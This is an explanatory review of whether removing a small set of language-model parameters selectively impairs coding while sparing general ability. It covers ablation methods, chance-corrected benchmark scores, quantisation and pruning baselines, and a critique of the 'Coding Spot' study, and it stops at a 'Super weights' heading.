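# Does removing a small set of parameters impair coding in language models and spare general language ability?

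## What it means to damage coding ability selectively

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A mid-sized open model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them. The model uses the same parameters to write Python and to answer a question about anatomy. Several research groups have asked whether a small share of them serves programming in particular. They remove a few parts of the network and test what it can still do, an approach that resembles the study of patients with brain injuries. Some of the groups report that coding ability collapses while most other abilities survive.

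Whether they are right matters to anyone who wants to study or change one ability on its own. If some parts of a model serve only coding, a researcher can study coding by examining just those parts, and a developer can remove coding, or keep it and discard everything else, with little damage to what remains. If coding shares its parts with other abilities, any such change affects those abilities too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, make this point about model editing, the practice of rewriting particular weights to change a stored fact. If the same weights support many tasks, the edit may disturb the other tasks too.

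### The parts that researchers remove

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running list the residual stream, and Li and Subramani describe it as a shared channel: each part of each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. Because the results accumulate in the stream, a part in an early layer can influence any part in a later one.

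A layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. The heads work in parallel and move information between positions in the text, for instance from the line that defines a variable to the line that uses it. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron's incoming weights determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights determine what it then adds to the stream. Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that designers introduced this arrangement to benefit from specialisation, so experts are a natural place to look for a part responsible for coding.

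These units differ enormously in size, so a claim that coding depends on "a small part" of a model means little unless it specifies the unit. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so five heads are about half a percent of its 1,024 heads. Removing 0.01% of the same model's weights means removing about 800,000 weights, which may be scattered through every layer. The models of two to four billion parameters that Li and Subramani studied each had between 234 and 1,188 heads and whole feed-forward blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

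### Zeros, averages and noise

A transformer has no neutral value for a part's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so an experimenter who removes a part has to replace its output with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros. For a single weight, this deletes one term from a sum. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over a set of reference texts.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to show why the choice of ablation method matters. Suppose that a head adds 100 to the stream whatever the text, and that training has adapted the later layers to this value. Zero ablation removes the 100 and may severely degrade the output, although the head carried no information about the text. Mean ablation keeps the 100 and removes only what varies between texts. In the study's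 own model, which continues number sequences, mean ablation of the first layer's heads raised the error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate the two kinds of harm. Ablating a part deletes information that later parts need. It can also give those parts a misleading value, so that they process the text as if it were a different text or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects what the part contributed. To estimate it, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that did the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with a task that required completing sentences with the right one of two names. For the median head or block, the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of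 the harm those two methods measured for a typical part came from the replacement value.

That should worry readers of the coding studies, since Bair and colleagues set heads to zero and Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Coding Spot*, set weights to zero. Zeroing can still be useful. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and uses zeros as a deliberately harsh test of what happens when a group is off completely. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the group under those conditions, which seems right. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more of the network to preserve performance under zero ablation, because zeroing even an irrelevant part can disrupt relevant parts further up.

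Perturbation is a gentler intervention that keeps every parameter but makes the values less accurate, by adding random noise or rounding them to fewer digits. Because these changes don't target particular parameters, they are useful for measuring how much general damage it takes to impair each ability.

### How researchers test coding and everything else

The standard code benchmark is HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote its 164 problems by hand so that the solutions would not already be in the training data. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the result against an average of 7.7 unit tests. MBPP, from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), has 974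 short, beginner-level problems with three tests each, and 500 of the problems are set aside for evaluation.

Both usually yield a score called pass@1. Chen and colleagues define pass@k as the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c pass, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For k = 1 this is c/n. Many evaluations simplify further and have the model choose the most probable token at every step. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that this amounts to a single deterministic attempt per problem. Passing one more HumanEval problem then raises the score by 0.6 percentage points.

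Most tests of general ability are multiple-choice instead. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which has questions in 57 subjects. *Voltic* (2026) uses four other common tests and classes them by the skill or knowledge they require: continuing a passage (HellaSwag), resolving an ambiguous reference (WinoGrande), understanding a text (BoolQ) and school science (ARC). The table lists these alongside the tests with written answers. Its numbers of answer options come from *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests.

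| Test | Task | Form of answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | complete a Python function | generated program | about 0% |
| MBPP | write a short Python function | generated program | about 0% |
| GSM8K | solve a grade-school mathematics problem | generated solution | about 0% |
| MMLU | answer an exam question | choice of 4 | 25% |
| ARC | answer a science question | choice of 4 (rarely 3 or 5) | about 25% |
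| HellaSwag | pick the best continuation | choice of 4 | 25% |
| WinoGrande | resolve an ambiguous sentence | choice of 2 | 50% |
| BoolQ | answer yes or no about a passage | choice of 2 | 50% |

A model can take a multiple-choice test without writing anything. The evaluation software counts the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Gu and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The prompt can list the options with letters, and the software compares the probabilities of the letters. Or the software can insert each full answer after the question and compare the probabilities of the answers, usually with some correction for length. Published scores for Llama 3 8B on the harder part of ARC include 78.6% by letters and 60.2% by full answers. A study of damage must therefore use the same procedure throughout. Even then, damage may affect the two scores differently,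 since a model could lose the ability to answer by letter but keep its knowledge of science.

A working program needs dozens of correct tokens in a row, and one misplaced bracket can make it fail, so damage unrelated to coding may lower a code score faster than a multiple-choice score. The same is true of GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution in full and guessing earns almost no points. That makes its format closer to HumanEval's than to MMLU's, yet *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the natural-language tests, and Kim and colleagues include it in their general average.

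### How much of an ability survives

Chance levels complicate every comparison between these tests. A model that knows nothing still scores about 25% on MMLU and about 0% on HumanEval, so a percentage drop means different things on each. The retained fraction corrects for this:

r = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

A hypothetical model scores 68% on a four-option test before the damage and 42% afterwards. Guessing would score 25% on average, so the model has gone from 43 points above chance to 17, and the share of its ability that is left is r = 17/43, or about 0.40. Dividing the raw scores would give 0.62, which would be correct for the same fall on a code test, where chance is zero. Comparing raw percentages therefore tends to underrate the damage to general ability and overrate how selective the damage to code is.

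The correction follows common practice. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, which documents a public ranking of open models, prescribes subtracting a random guesser's score and rescaling the remainder to run from 0 to 100. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) writes the same operation as (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is accuracy and b is the accuracy expected by chance. Dividing the corrected score after the damage by the one before cancels the factor 1 − b, which leaves r.

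*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* defines b as the accuracy of the best constant answer, which can exceed one divided by the number of options. In a yes-or-no test with more yeses than noes, for example, a broken model that always answers yes scores above 50%. When researchers try several prompts and report the best score, *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) recommends comparing it with the best of several random guessers, which on average scores higher than a single guesser. If the intact model scores barely above chance, the denominator of r is tiny, so small changes in score change r a lot. Even with a suitable b, r doesn't measure selectivity by itself, because it corrects for guessing but not for differences between tests in how easily damage lowers their scores.

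### Three pictures of where coding sits

Kim and colleagues make the boldest proposal, a "Coding Spot", which is a subset of parameters specialised for programming. They compare it to Broca's and Wernicke's areas, regions of the human brain associated with language. If a model has a separate coding component, removing it should bring r for code close to zero and leave r for everything else close to one. Removing parts that serve some other ability should spare code.

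A more modest view is that coding has few or no parts of its own and relies on parts it shares with related abilities. Programming and mathematics problems both require keeping track of quantities and following steps in order. If this view is right, removing "coding" parts should hurt mathematics badly and do less harm to tasks less like coding, such as commonsense questions. Kim and colleagues come closer to this view when they conclude that the parameters they identified also support mathematical reasoning. Some parts may be shared even more widely. Bair and colleagues found what they call universal heads, whose removal harms many abilities, and a search for parts that matter to coding can easily pick out these heads.

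Coding may instead be spread over the whole network. Then no small set of parameters is special to it, and the loss should depend mostly on how many parameters are removed and how roughly, and little on which ability was used to choose them. A steep drop in HumanEval scores doesn't refute this, because diffuse damage will also lower the code score first if programs are easier to spoil than multiple-choice answers.

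These pictures have no sharp boundaries between them, and a model might fit one at the level of attention heads and another at the level of neurons.

### Necessary parts, sufficient parts and double dissociation

A part is necessary for an ability if the ability fails without it, and sufficient if the ability survives when everything else is removed. Ablating a small set of parts tests only whether they are necessary. A part can be necessary for an ability without containing it, as a computer's power cable is necessary for running a word processor but doesn't contain the program.

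Removing a set of parts can break a task even when keeping only those parts fails to preserve it. Bair and colleagues report that in preliminary trials, models that kept only the heads specific to a task performed it poorly, and they conclude that critical processing happens elsewhere. *Through the Looking Glass* tested both removing and keeping parts for individual predictions. Removing the parts it had identified broke the prediction quickly, and results for three choices of replacement value agreed to within seven percentage points. When it kept those parts and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33% of cases if the replacements were zeros and in 3% if they were values from a different input.

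A part that is necessary for an ability is not always specific to it. To test for specificity in their patients, neuropsychologists looked for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms ability 1 but not ability 2, while damage to part B harms ability 2 but not ability 1. The second result is needed because, if damage to A impairs coding and spares commonsense, coding may just be the more fragile ability. If damage to B also impairs commonsense and spares coding, a difference in fragility cannot explain both results. Even a double dissociation shows only that the two abilities depend on partly different parts, and they may still share many others.

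Li and Subramani ran a comparison of this kind on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and ARC. For each task, they zeroed the parts that mattered most and measured the drop in accuracy. They then zeroed the parts chosen for each of the other five tasks and measured the drop on the original task. They call the difference between the first drop and the average of the other five the specificity gap. Because every drop is measured on the same test, the test's fragility alone cannot produce a gap.

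When the units were heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the gap was 0.7 percentage points under one method of scoring importance and 5.4 under another. Removing another task's parts impaired performance on a task about as much as removing its own. When the units were single neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example, so the sets explain rather little of how the model performs the task as a whole. None of the six tasks involved writing code.

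## How random damage affects code and general benchmarks

Most of the coding studies remove one set of parameters, then compare the model's scores on programming tests with its scores on general tests, which are mostly multiple-choice. This comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how damage that doesn't target coding affects the same scores.

### Why longer answers fail first

Suppose a program has 100 tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one wrong independently with probability e. The program then works with probability (1 − e)^100. At an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 90%. If damage raises the error rate to 1%, the program works only 37% of the time, while accuracy on a one-token answer, such as the letter of an option, falls only from 99.9% to 99%. The coding score is now 40% of its original value, and the question-answering score is 99% of its original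 value. The damage made every token less reliable by the same amount, and the example has no coding component, but anyone who saw only these scores would suspect that the damage had hit one.

This example is much simplified. Critics of language models have used the same calculation, a 1% error rate over 100 tokens, to argue that long outputs must fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that models write coherent text over several pages and often correct themselves, and proposes instead that a few key tokens account for most of the risk. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct output is roughly (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k), where e_key is the error rate of the key tokens and e_non, that of the ordinary tokens, is much lower. If only ten of the 100 tokens can go wrong, the same damage leaves a 90% chance of a correct output, compared with 99% for a single-token answer,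 and most of the apparent selectivity disappears. The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits while three open models worked on 13 tasks, and found the models more vulnerable while they were processing the prompt or producing the first token than later on.

The other large simplification is the assumption that only one program is correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats a single wrong token as fatal only if the output must match a reference exactly. Otherwise, the output fails once its accumulated errors exceed some tolerance. Code lies somewhere between these cases, since a missing bracket breaks the program but a different variable name does no harm if the model uses it consistently. The arithmetic therefore shows the direction of the bias, but experiments are needed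 to measure its size.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation is the best-studied form of untargeted damage. To save memory, developers store each weight with eight, four or even two bits instead of the usual 16, which rounds it to the nearest of a few permitted values. Some methods limit the error in weights that matter on a sample of text, but they are not designed to spare or harm a particular ability.

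Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs*, quantised Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models and ran code, mathematics and multiple-choice tests on each version. The table gives the retained fractions at about two bits per weight, calculated from their scores with a chance level of 25% for MMLU and HellaSwag. The fractions are relative to the most precise version tested of each model, which was 16-bit for the three smallest models, 8-bit for the 7B and 5-bit for the 14B.

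| Qwen2.5 model | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 1.5B | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 3B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 7B | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 14B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Random damage lowered code scores more than scores on either multiple-choice test in all five models. In the 3B model, HumanEval fell from 54.9% to 31.1%, while HellaSwag fell only from 75.3% to 68.6%. But scores on GSM8K, a math benchmark, fell further than code scores in the two smallest models and about as far in the 3B model. If a researcher had removed "coding neurons" and measured only HumanEval and HellaSwag, the same results would wrongly suggest that the removal had targeted coding.

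In the 7B and 14B models, coding scores fell further than mathematics scores. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its scores have a standard error of three to four points, and the 14B model's loss of 7.3 points is weak evidence that code is especially vulnerable. The 7B model's loss of 17 points is harder to attribute to noise, so rounding may have hurt its coding a little more than its mathematics.

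The amount of damage matters as much as the kind of test. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) reports MMLU and GSM8K scores for Llama 3.1 8B at three levels of precision. At four bits, the model retained 0.95 of its ability on MMLU and 0.90 on GSM8K. At three bits, it retained 0.63 on MMLU and 0.18 on GSM8K, where its score fell from 56.8% to 10.2%. At two bits, it scored 1% on GSM8K and 24.2% on MMLU, which is chance level. The gap between the tests was large only at three bits, and neither test involves writing code. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more generally that four-bit models keep most of their performance, two-bit models often degrade on all tasks, and differences between tasks emerge at three bits. A study that tests only one level of damage can therefore find a large difference between tasks or none, depending on the level.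 Nominal bit-width is also a poor measure of damage, since the Qwen models still worked in a two-bit format that uses a different rounding method from the one under which Llama failed.

*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) finds that quantised Qwen2.5 models lose much more on mathematics than on general tests such as HellaSwag, where the average loss was under four points. It concludes that quantisation disproportionately affects mathematical reasoning. That may be true, but most of the general tests are multiple-choice, so the evidence for a special weakness in mathematics has the same flaw as the evidence for one in code.

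### The same questions in two formats

The comparisons so far differ in both the ability tested and the question format. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the questions fixed and changed only the format. They removed half of Qwen3-8B's weights, without retraining, using Wanda, a standard pruning method that scores each weight by its size and the strength of its usual input. The intact and pruned models then answered 200 factual questions in each of several languages, using three formats. They wrote the answer unaided, wrote it with four candidates listed in the prompt, and took an ordinary multiple-choice test with the same four candidates.

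Wen and colleagues divided each format's loss in accuracy by the most it could have lost. This ratio was 0.21 for free answers, 0.10 when the candidate answers were shown and 0.05 for multiple choice. By this measure, pruning harmed free answers about four times as much as multiple choice, although the questions required the same knowledge. Of the questions that the intact model answered correctly both with and without a list of options, the pruned model could answer 27% only with the list. This share was lowest for English, at 12%, and reached 50% for Bengali. Using harder wrong options barely changed the overall result.

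These answers were short, so accumulating errors cannot be the whole explanation. When the pruned model could still choose the right answer but no longer write it, the answer's first token had typically dropped from most probable to third or fourth among about 152,000 tokens. A model that always writes its most probable token then goes wrong immediately, whereas in a multiple-choice test the right answer only has to be more probable than three others. When Wen and colleagues let the models make ten varied attempts at each question, the share of questions with at least one right answer hardly fell, from 57.0% before pruning to 56.3% after it. With a single deterministic attempt, it fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. HumanEval also usually allows one deterministic attempt, so it can make an ability look lost when the right answer has only become slightly less probable than a few alternatives. This explanation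 applies less well to smaller Qwen models, which more often lost the ability to recognise the answer as well.

### Removing whole layers

Much larger gaps come from layer pruning, which deletes entire layers to make a model faster. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed about a quarter of the layers from four models and then trained the pruned models further to repair some of the harm. Without regard to any ability, they removed either the last layers or those whose output most resembled their input. Their published retention figures are ratios of raw scores, so the table below recalculates the multiple-choice columns to allow for guessing. HumanEval+ is the HumanEval problem set with many more unit tests.

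| Model | Layers removed | Repair data | HumanEval+ | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | last | the intact model's answers to general prompts (Alpaca) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | least change | the intact model's answers to prompts from Dolci | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | least change | published answers from Dolci | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

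After random damage, Gemma's scores look like the result of removing parameters specific to coding. HumanEval+ fell from about 36% to 3.7%, while MMLU fell only from about 57% to 52.9%. But the parameters were not chosen for any role in coding, and GSM8K also fell, from about 60% to 2.8%. Multiple-choice scores do not always hold up either. Qwen's MMLU score fell as far as its GSM8K score, though its HellaSwag score held up much better than both. Correcting for chance also shrinks some of the gaps. Llama kept 83% of its raw HellaSwag score, but its chance-corrected retained fraction is 0.70, not far above the 0.63 for code.

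Shrestha and colleagues also examined how the pruned models failed, by removing one layer at a time. Removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased unbalanced parentheses. Removing layers near the middle of Llama caused substantial losses even on 200 small sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the model had to produce only a single digit. Some of the fall in GSM8K therefore comes from worse arithmetic at individual steps, which longer answers make more visible. The model also has to write out summaries of news articles, but these mostly survived the removal of single layers. A summary can lose a few words and still resemble the reference, so the need for an exact result seems to matter more than the need to write.

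### Long and short programs

The same damage can lower scores on some code tests more than others, as would be expected if length and difficulty make a test fragile. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, removed 30% of the feed-forward neurons from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They let the model attempt each problem up to 512 times and counted the problems it solved at least once. The pruned model solved 97.5% as many problems as the intact model on HumanEval+, but only 67.6% as many on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems. The intact model's responses averaged 270 tokens on HumanEval+ and 3,489 on LiveCodeBench.

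Because the harder test also started with a lower score, Song and Zheng next took only the 28 LiveCodeBench problems that the intact model had solved in every attempt, and split them in half by the length of its responses. After pruning, the success rate per attempt fell from 100% to 65.0% for the half with shorter responses and to 29.9% for the half with longer ones. With only 14 problems in each half, the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the longer-response half lost more at every amount of neuron pruning they tried between 5% and 50%, in two models and on both code tests. They note that length may be a proxy for other demands of a problem.

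Quantisation produces the same spread in a far larger model. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) reports scores for DeepSeek-V3 at about two bits. The model kept 0.93 of its score on the beginner-level MBPP, 0.74 on LiveCodeBench and 0.95 on MMLU. A study would therefore have found a clear gap between code and general knowledge if it measured code with LiveCodeBench, but almost none if it used MBPP. Outside programming, the model kept 0.91 of its score on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and 0.54 on the harder AIME examination.

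### When knowledge fails first

Random damage can impair a general benchmark more than a coding one. The DeepSeek model retained only about 0.61 of its original score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, much less than it retained on the coding benchmark MBPP. This is not a clean reversal of the format effect, because evaluators usually let a model reason in writing before it answers GPQA.

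Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found a reversal in an older study, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, which controlled the format better by requiring an exact match throughout. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models of 13 to 33 billion parameters to find how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. When the models had to recall facts from training, the limit was 30% of the weights on one set of questions and 40% on another. The limit rose to between 50% and 60% when the prompt contained the evidence, and to 70% when the prompt contradicted what the models had learned and they had to follow the prompt. The models could also learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt with 60% of their weights removed.

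The two patterns are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Damaged models retain the ability to choose from a list more easily than the ability to write an exact answer. Among exact answers, those that depend on a particular fact from training fail before those that the model can work out from the prompt. MMLU tests facts but includes the right answer among its options, which may be why its scores often survive. A HumanEval prompt describes the task in full, but the solution still has to be exact and fairly long. If the coding studies had used open factual questions to test general ability, some of them might have reported that coding was the more robust ability. The work of Wen and colleagues also suggests that some of the facts that Jin and colleagues' models failed to recall may only have stopped being the top-ranked answer.

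### Adding random noise

Rounding and pruning follow fixed rules and so damage a given model the same way every time, but random noise damages it differently with each draw, which shows how much the pattern of losses varies by chance. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small, normally distributed random numbers to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models, using 500 different draws. They tested each altered model on seven tasks, including MBPP, GSM8K, story writing and chemistry. Some draws improved performance on one task and impaired it on others. To measure this, they ranked the 500 models on each task and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from one. The result is near zero if the same models do well on every task, and near one if success on one task doesn't predict success on another. It rose steadily with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that any large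 pretrained model has weights close to those of specialist models for many tasks.

That conclusion is in some doubt. Rankings ignore the size of differences, so noise that barely affected any task would also produce unrelated rankings. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar search on GSM8K with 18 models and 300 draws. It kept the 20 draws that scored best on one set of problems and tested them on another. On average, only a fifth of them still beat the original model, and in six of the models none did. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the reported gains but matched or exceeded them on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights, by adding a random bias to the model's output scores and combining the best variants by vote.

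The dispute about specialists makes little difference to the lesion studies. Either way, one random change to the weights can lower the MBPP score and leave the chemistry score unchanged, and another can do the opposite. A single random removal is therefore a poor baseline, and the effect of a targeted removal has to stand out from the spread of effects across many random ones. Gan and Isola's experiments don't show how wide the gap between code and multiple-choice scores becomes under noise, because their tasks include nothing like MMLU or HellaSwag. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tests the robustness of quantised models on HumanEval and MBPP, but it doesn't include a general benchmark either.

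### How large a gap needs no coding component

In the 3B Qwen model, untargeted rounding left the retained fraction of the HumanEval score as much as 0.30 below that of HellaSwag. In Gemma, untargeted layer removal left HumanEval+ 0.77 below MMLU. General damage can therefore produce a near-total loss of coding with MMLU mostly intact, so a study that reports this pattern has not yet shown that it removed parameters specific to coding. If the study removed only a few hundred weights instead of a quarter of the layers, those weights are extraordinarily important, but they may not matter specifically for coding.

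Coding scores follow GSM8K much more closely than MMLU. Across the eight models in the two tables, code retained at most 0.12 less than GSM8K, and in three of them it retained more. A targeted removal that halved the coding score but left the GSM8K score nearly intact would be well outside this range, whereas the same gap between code and MMLU would not be well outside the range for MMLU. The 0.12 figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from just eight models, five of them from one study of one model family.

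Mathematics also has a drawback as a comparison, because coding and mathematics may use some of the same parts of the model. If a removal lowers both scores, GSM8K scores are not enough to tell whether it damaged a shared part or impaired any task that needs an exact written answer. Open factual questions like those Wen and colleagues used would help to separate the two, because the model must write an exact answer itself but do very little calculation.

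## Zeroing the individual weights that score highest for code

Untargeted damage can make a model look as if it had lost coding in particular. In their study of the "Coding Spot", Kim and colleagues instead removed the weights that scored highest for importance to code. If those weights form a separate coding component, removing them should produce a different pattern of losses from untargeted damage. Zeroing 0.0025% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, about 200,000, cut its HumanEval score by almost four-fifths. It also almost eliminated the model's ability in mathematics and removed about half of its above-chance performance on three multiple-choice tests. These losses contradict the researchers' claim in their abstract that such changes largely preserve non-coding abilities.

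All the study's numbers here come from its December 2024 preprint. The version Kim and colleagues published in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2026 has the same abstract. In an online summary of that version, they mention control tasks that check non-coding abilities, but they don't mention removing random weights as a control. The preprint doesn't include that control either, or a comparison with weights chosen for their importance to ordinary text.

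### Scoring a weight by its gradient

Zeroing eight billion weights one at a time to see which ones matter would take far too long, so Kim and colleagues estimated each weight's importance from its gradient. The gradient measures how much the model's prediction error would change if the weight moved slightly. Multiplying it by the weight gives an estimate of what would happen if the weight moved all the way to zero:

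change in error ≈ −(weight × gradient)

For example, zeroing a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 should raise the error by about 0.01. A weight of 0.005 with the same gradient should raise it by only 0.0001. The importance score is the size of this change without its sign, |gradient| × |weight|, so a weight whose removal would improve the model's predictions scores as highly as one whose removal would worsen them by the same amount.

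Kim and colleagues applied this to three instruction-following models: CodeLlama 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained the models further on programs in ten languages, including Java, Rust and Bash, calculated every weight's score for each language, and added up the ten scores. They filtered out text that wasn't code so that weights used for general reasoning or following instructions would not score highly. They then zeroed the weights with the highest totals, from 0.0025% to 0.25% of the model. HumanEval tests Python, which was not among the ten languages, so a fall in the HumanEval score cannot come from zeroing weights that matter only for those ten.

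The estimate takes little compute but is rough. It assumes that the error changes linearly as the weight shrinks to zero, which is a good approximation only for small changes, and it doesn't account for how 200,000 simultaneous removals affect each other. It can also miss essential weights. Training adjusts a weight until small changes no longer help, so the average gradient can be close to zero even if the model would fail without the weight.

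### Mathematics fell further than coding

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B at the smallest removal, 0.0025%. The last column gives the retained fraction, adjusted for guessing.

| Test | Before | After | Raw score kept | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.56% | 20.12% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GSM8K | 76.72% | 2.35% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 67.96% | 42.32% | 0.62 | 0.40 |
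| HellaSwag | 59.10% | 44.47% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| WinoGrande | 73.64% | 60.14% | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Raw scores on the multiple-choice tests make zeroing these weights look more selective for code than it is, because they include answers a model would get right by guessing. On WinoGrande, for example, the model kept 82% of its raw score but only 43% of its advantage over guessing.

Mathematics is a bigger problem for the claim, since the model lost 97% of its GSM8K score but only 79% of its HumanEval score. Kim and colleagues conclude that the weights also support mathematical reasoning, which could explain the fall in GSM8K. But the retained fractions for HellaSwag and WinoGrande also fell to about a half, and neither test requires calculation, so if the weights support reasoning, they also support much else.

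Two-bit rounding, which targets no ability, produced a similar pattern in the 1.5B Qwen model. Scores again fell most on GSM8K, followed by HumanEval, MMLU and HellaSwag. The losses in Llama are larger but follow the same order, so that order is not evidence of a coding component.

Larger removals impair general language ability as well as coding. When Kim and colleagues zeroed 0.09% of the weights, about seven million, the multiple-choice scores were also close to chance. Removing less than 0.0025% might have impaired coding with less general harm, but they didn't test this.

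### How the intact model could score 97.56%

The HumanEval score before the removal is implausibly high for a model of this size. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured 62.8% for the same model in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, with one deterministic attempt per problem. Kim and colleagues do not state how they scored HumanEval, but they most likely gave the model many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed.

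CodeLlama's scores fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues report 87.2% for the intact CodeLlama 7B, whereas *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) lists 34.8% for that model with one attempt, 64.3% with ten and 88.1% with 100. *Code Llama* (2023), which introduced the model, reports a similar rise for the version without instruction training, from 33.5% with one attempt to 85.9% with 100. The Llama percentages also correspond to whole numbers of problems, 160 out of 164 before the removal and 33 after it. Counting every problem solved at least once would produce whole numbers, but so would making one attempt per problem.

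If this is right, the comparison between coding and mathematics is less clear than it looks. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, allowing ten attempts at each question hid almost all the harm from pruning. Allowing many attempts at HumanEval but one at GSM8K would have hidden harm to coding but not to mathematics. With one attempt at each, the two scores might have fallen equally far. But the damage to coding would be more severe than the score suggests, since the damaged model would have failed 131 of the 164 problems on every attempt.

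### The monosemanticity score

Kim and colleagues summarise selectivity in a single number, which they call the monosemanticity score:

M = fall in the code score / (1 + average fall in the general scores)

Both falls are in percentage points. The name comes from research on monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one kind of input. The score, however, only compares how far benchmark results fall and doesn't measure responses.

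For Llama 3.1 8B at 0.0025%, the code score fell by 77.4 points. The four general tests in the table fell by an average of 32.0 points, so M is 77.4/33.0, or about 2.3. (This calculation leaves out TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that Kim and colleagues also used.) A value of 2.3 suggests that the removal harmed coding more than twice as much as everything else.

Suppose instead that the removal had destroyed the model completely. HumanEval and GSM8K scores would fall to zero, but multiple-choice scores would fall only to chance, a drop of 43 points on MMLU, 34 on HellaSwag and 24 on WinoGrande. The average general fall would be 44.4 points, and M would be 97.6/45.4, or about 2.2. By this measure, removing the supposed Coding Spot was barely more selective than destroying the whole model would have been.

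The score also depends on the amount of damage. M is 5 if code falls by ten points and general ability by one, but 8.9 if they fall by 80 and eight points, although the ratio is the same. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the score of small removals relative to large ones. Values of M are therefore hard to compare between models, or between amounts of removal in the same model.

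### Why weights that matter for code often matter for everything

To predict the next token in a program, a model has to recognise where it is in the text, copy names that appeared earlier, match opening and closing brackets, and make sense of English words in function names. It uses many of the same skills to continue a news article. Kim and colleagues filtered prose out of the data, but predicting the remaining code still requires these skills.

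A ranking based only on code cannot distinguish a weight that matters only for code from one that matters for all text. Suppose that zeroing weight A raises the prediction error by 0.5 on both code and ordinary prose, while zeroing weight B raises it by 0.1 on code and not at all on prose. A ranks higher, although only B is specific to code. If the weights that matter for every task have the largest effects, they will fill the top of the list, and zeroing a very small set may be the least specific to code. That would fit the heavy general damage seen when only 0.0025% of the weights are zeroed.

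### Super weights

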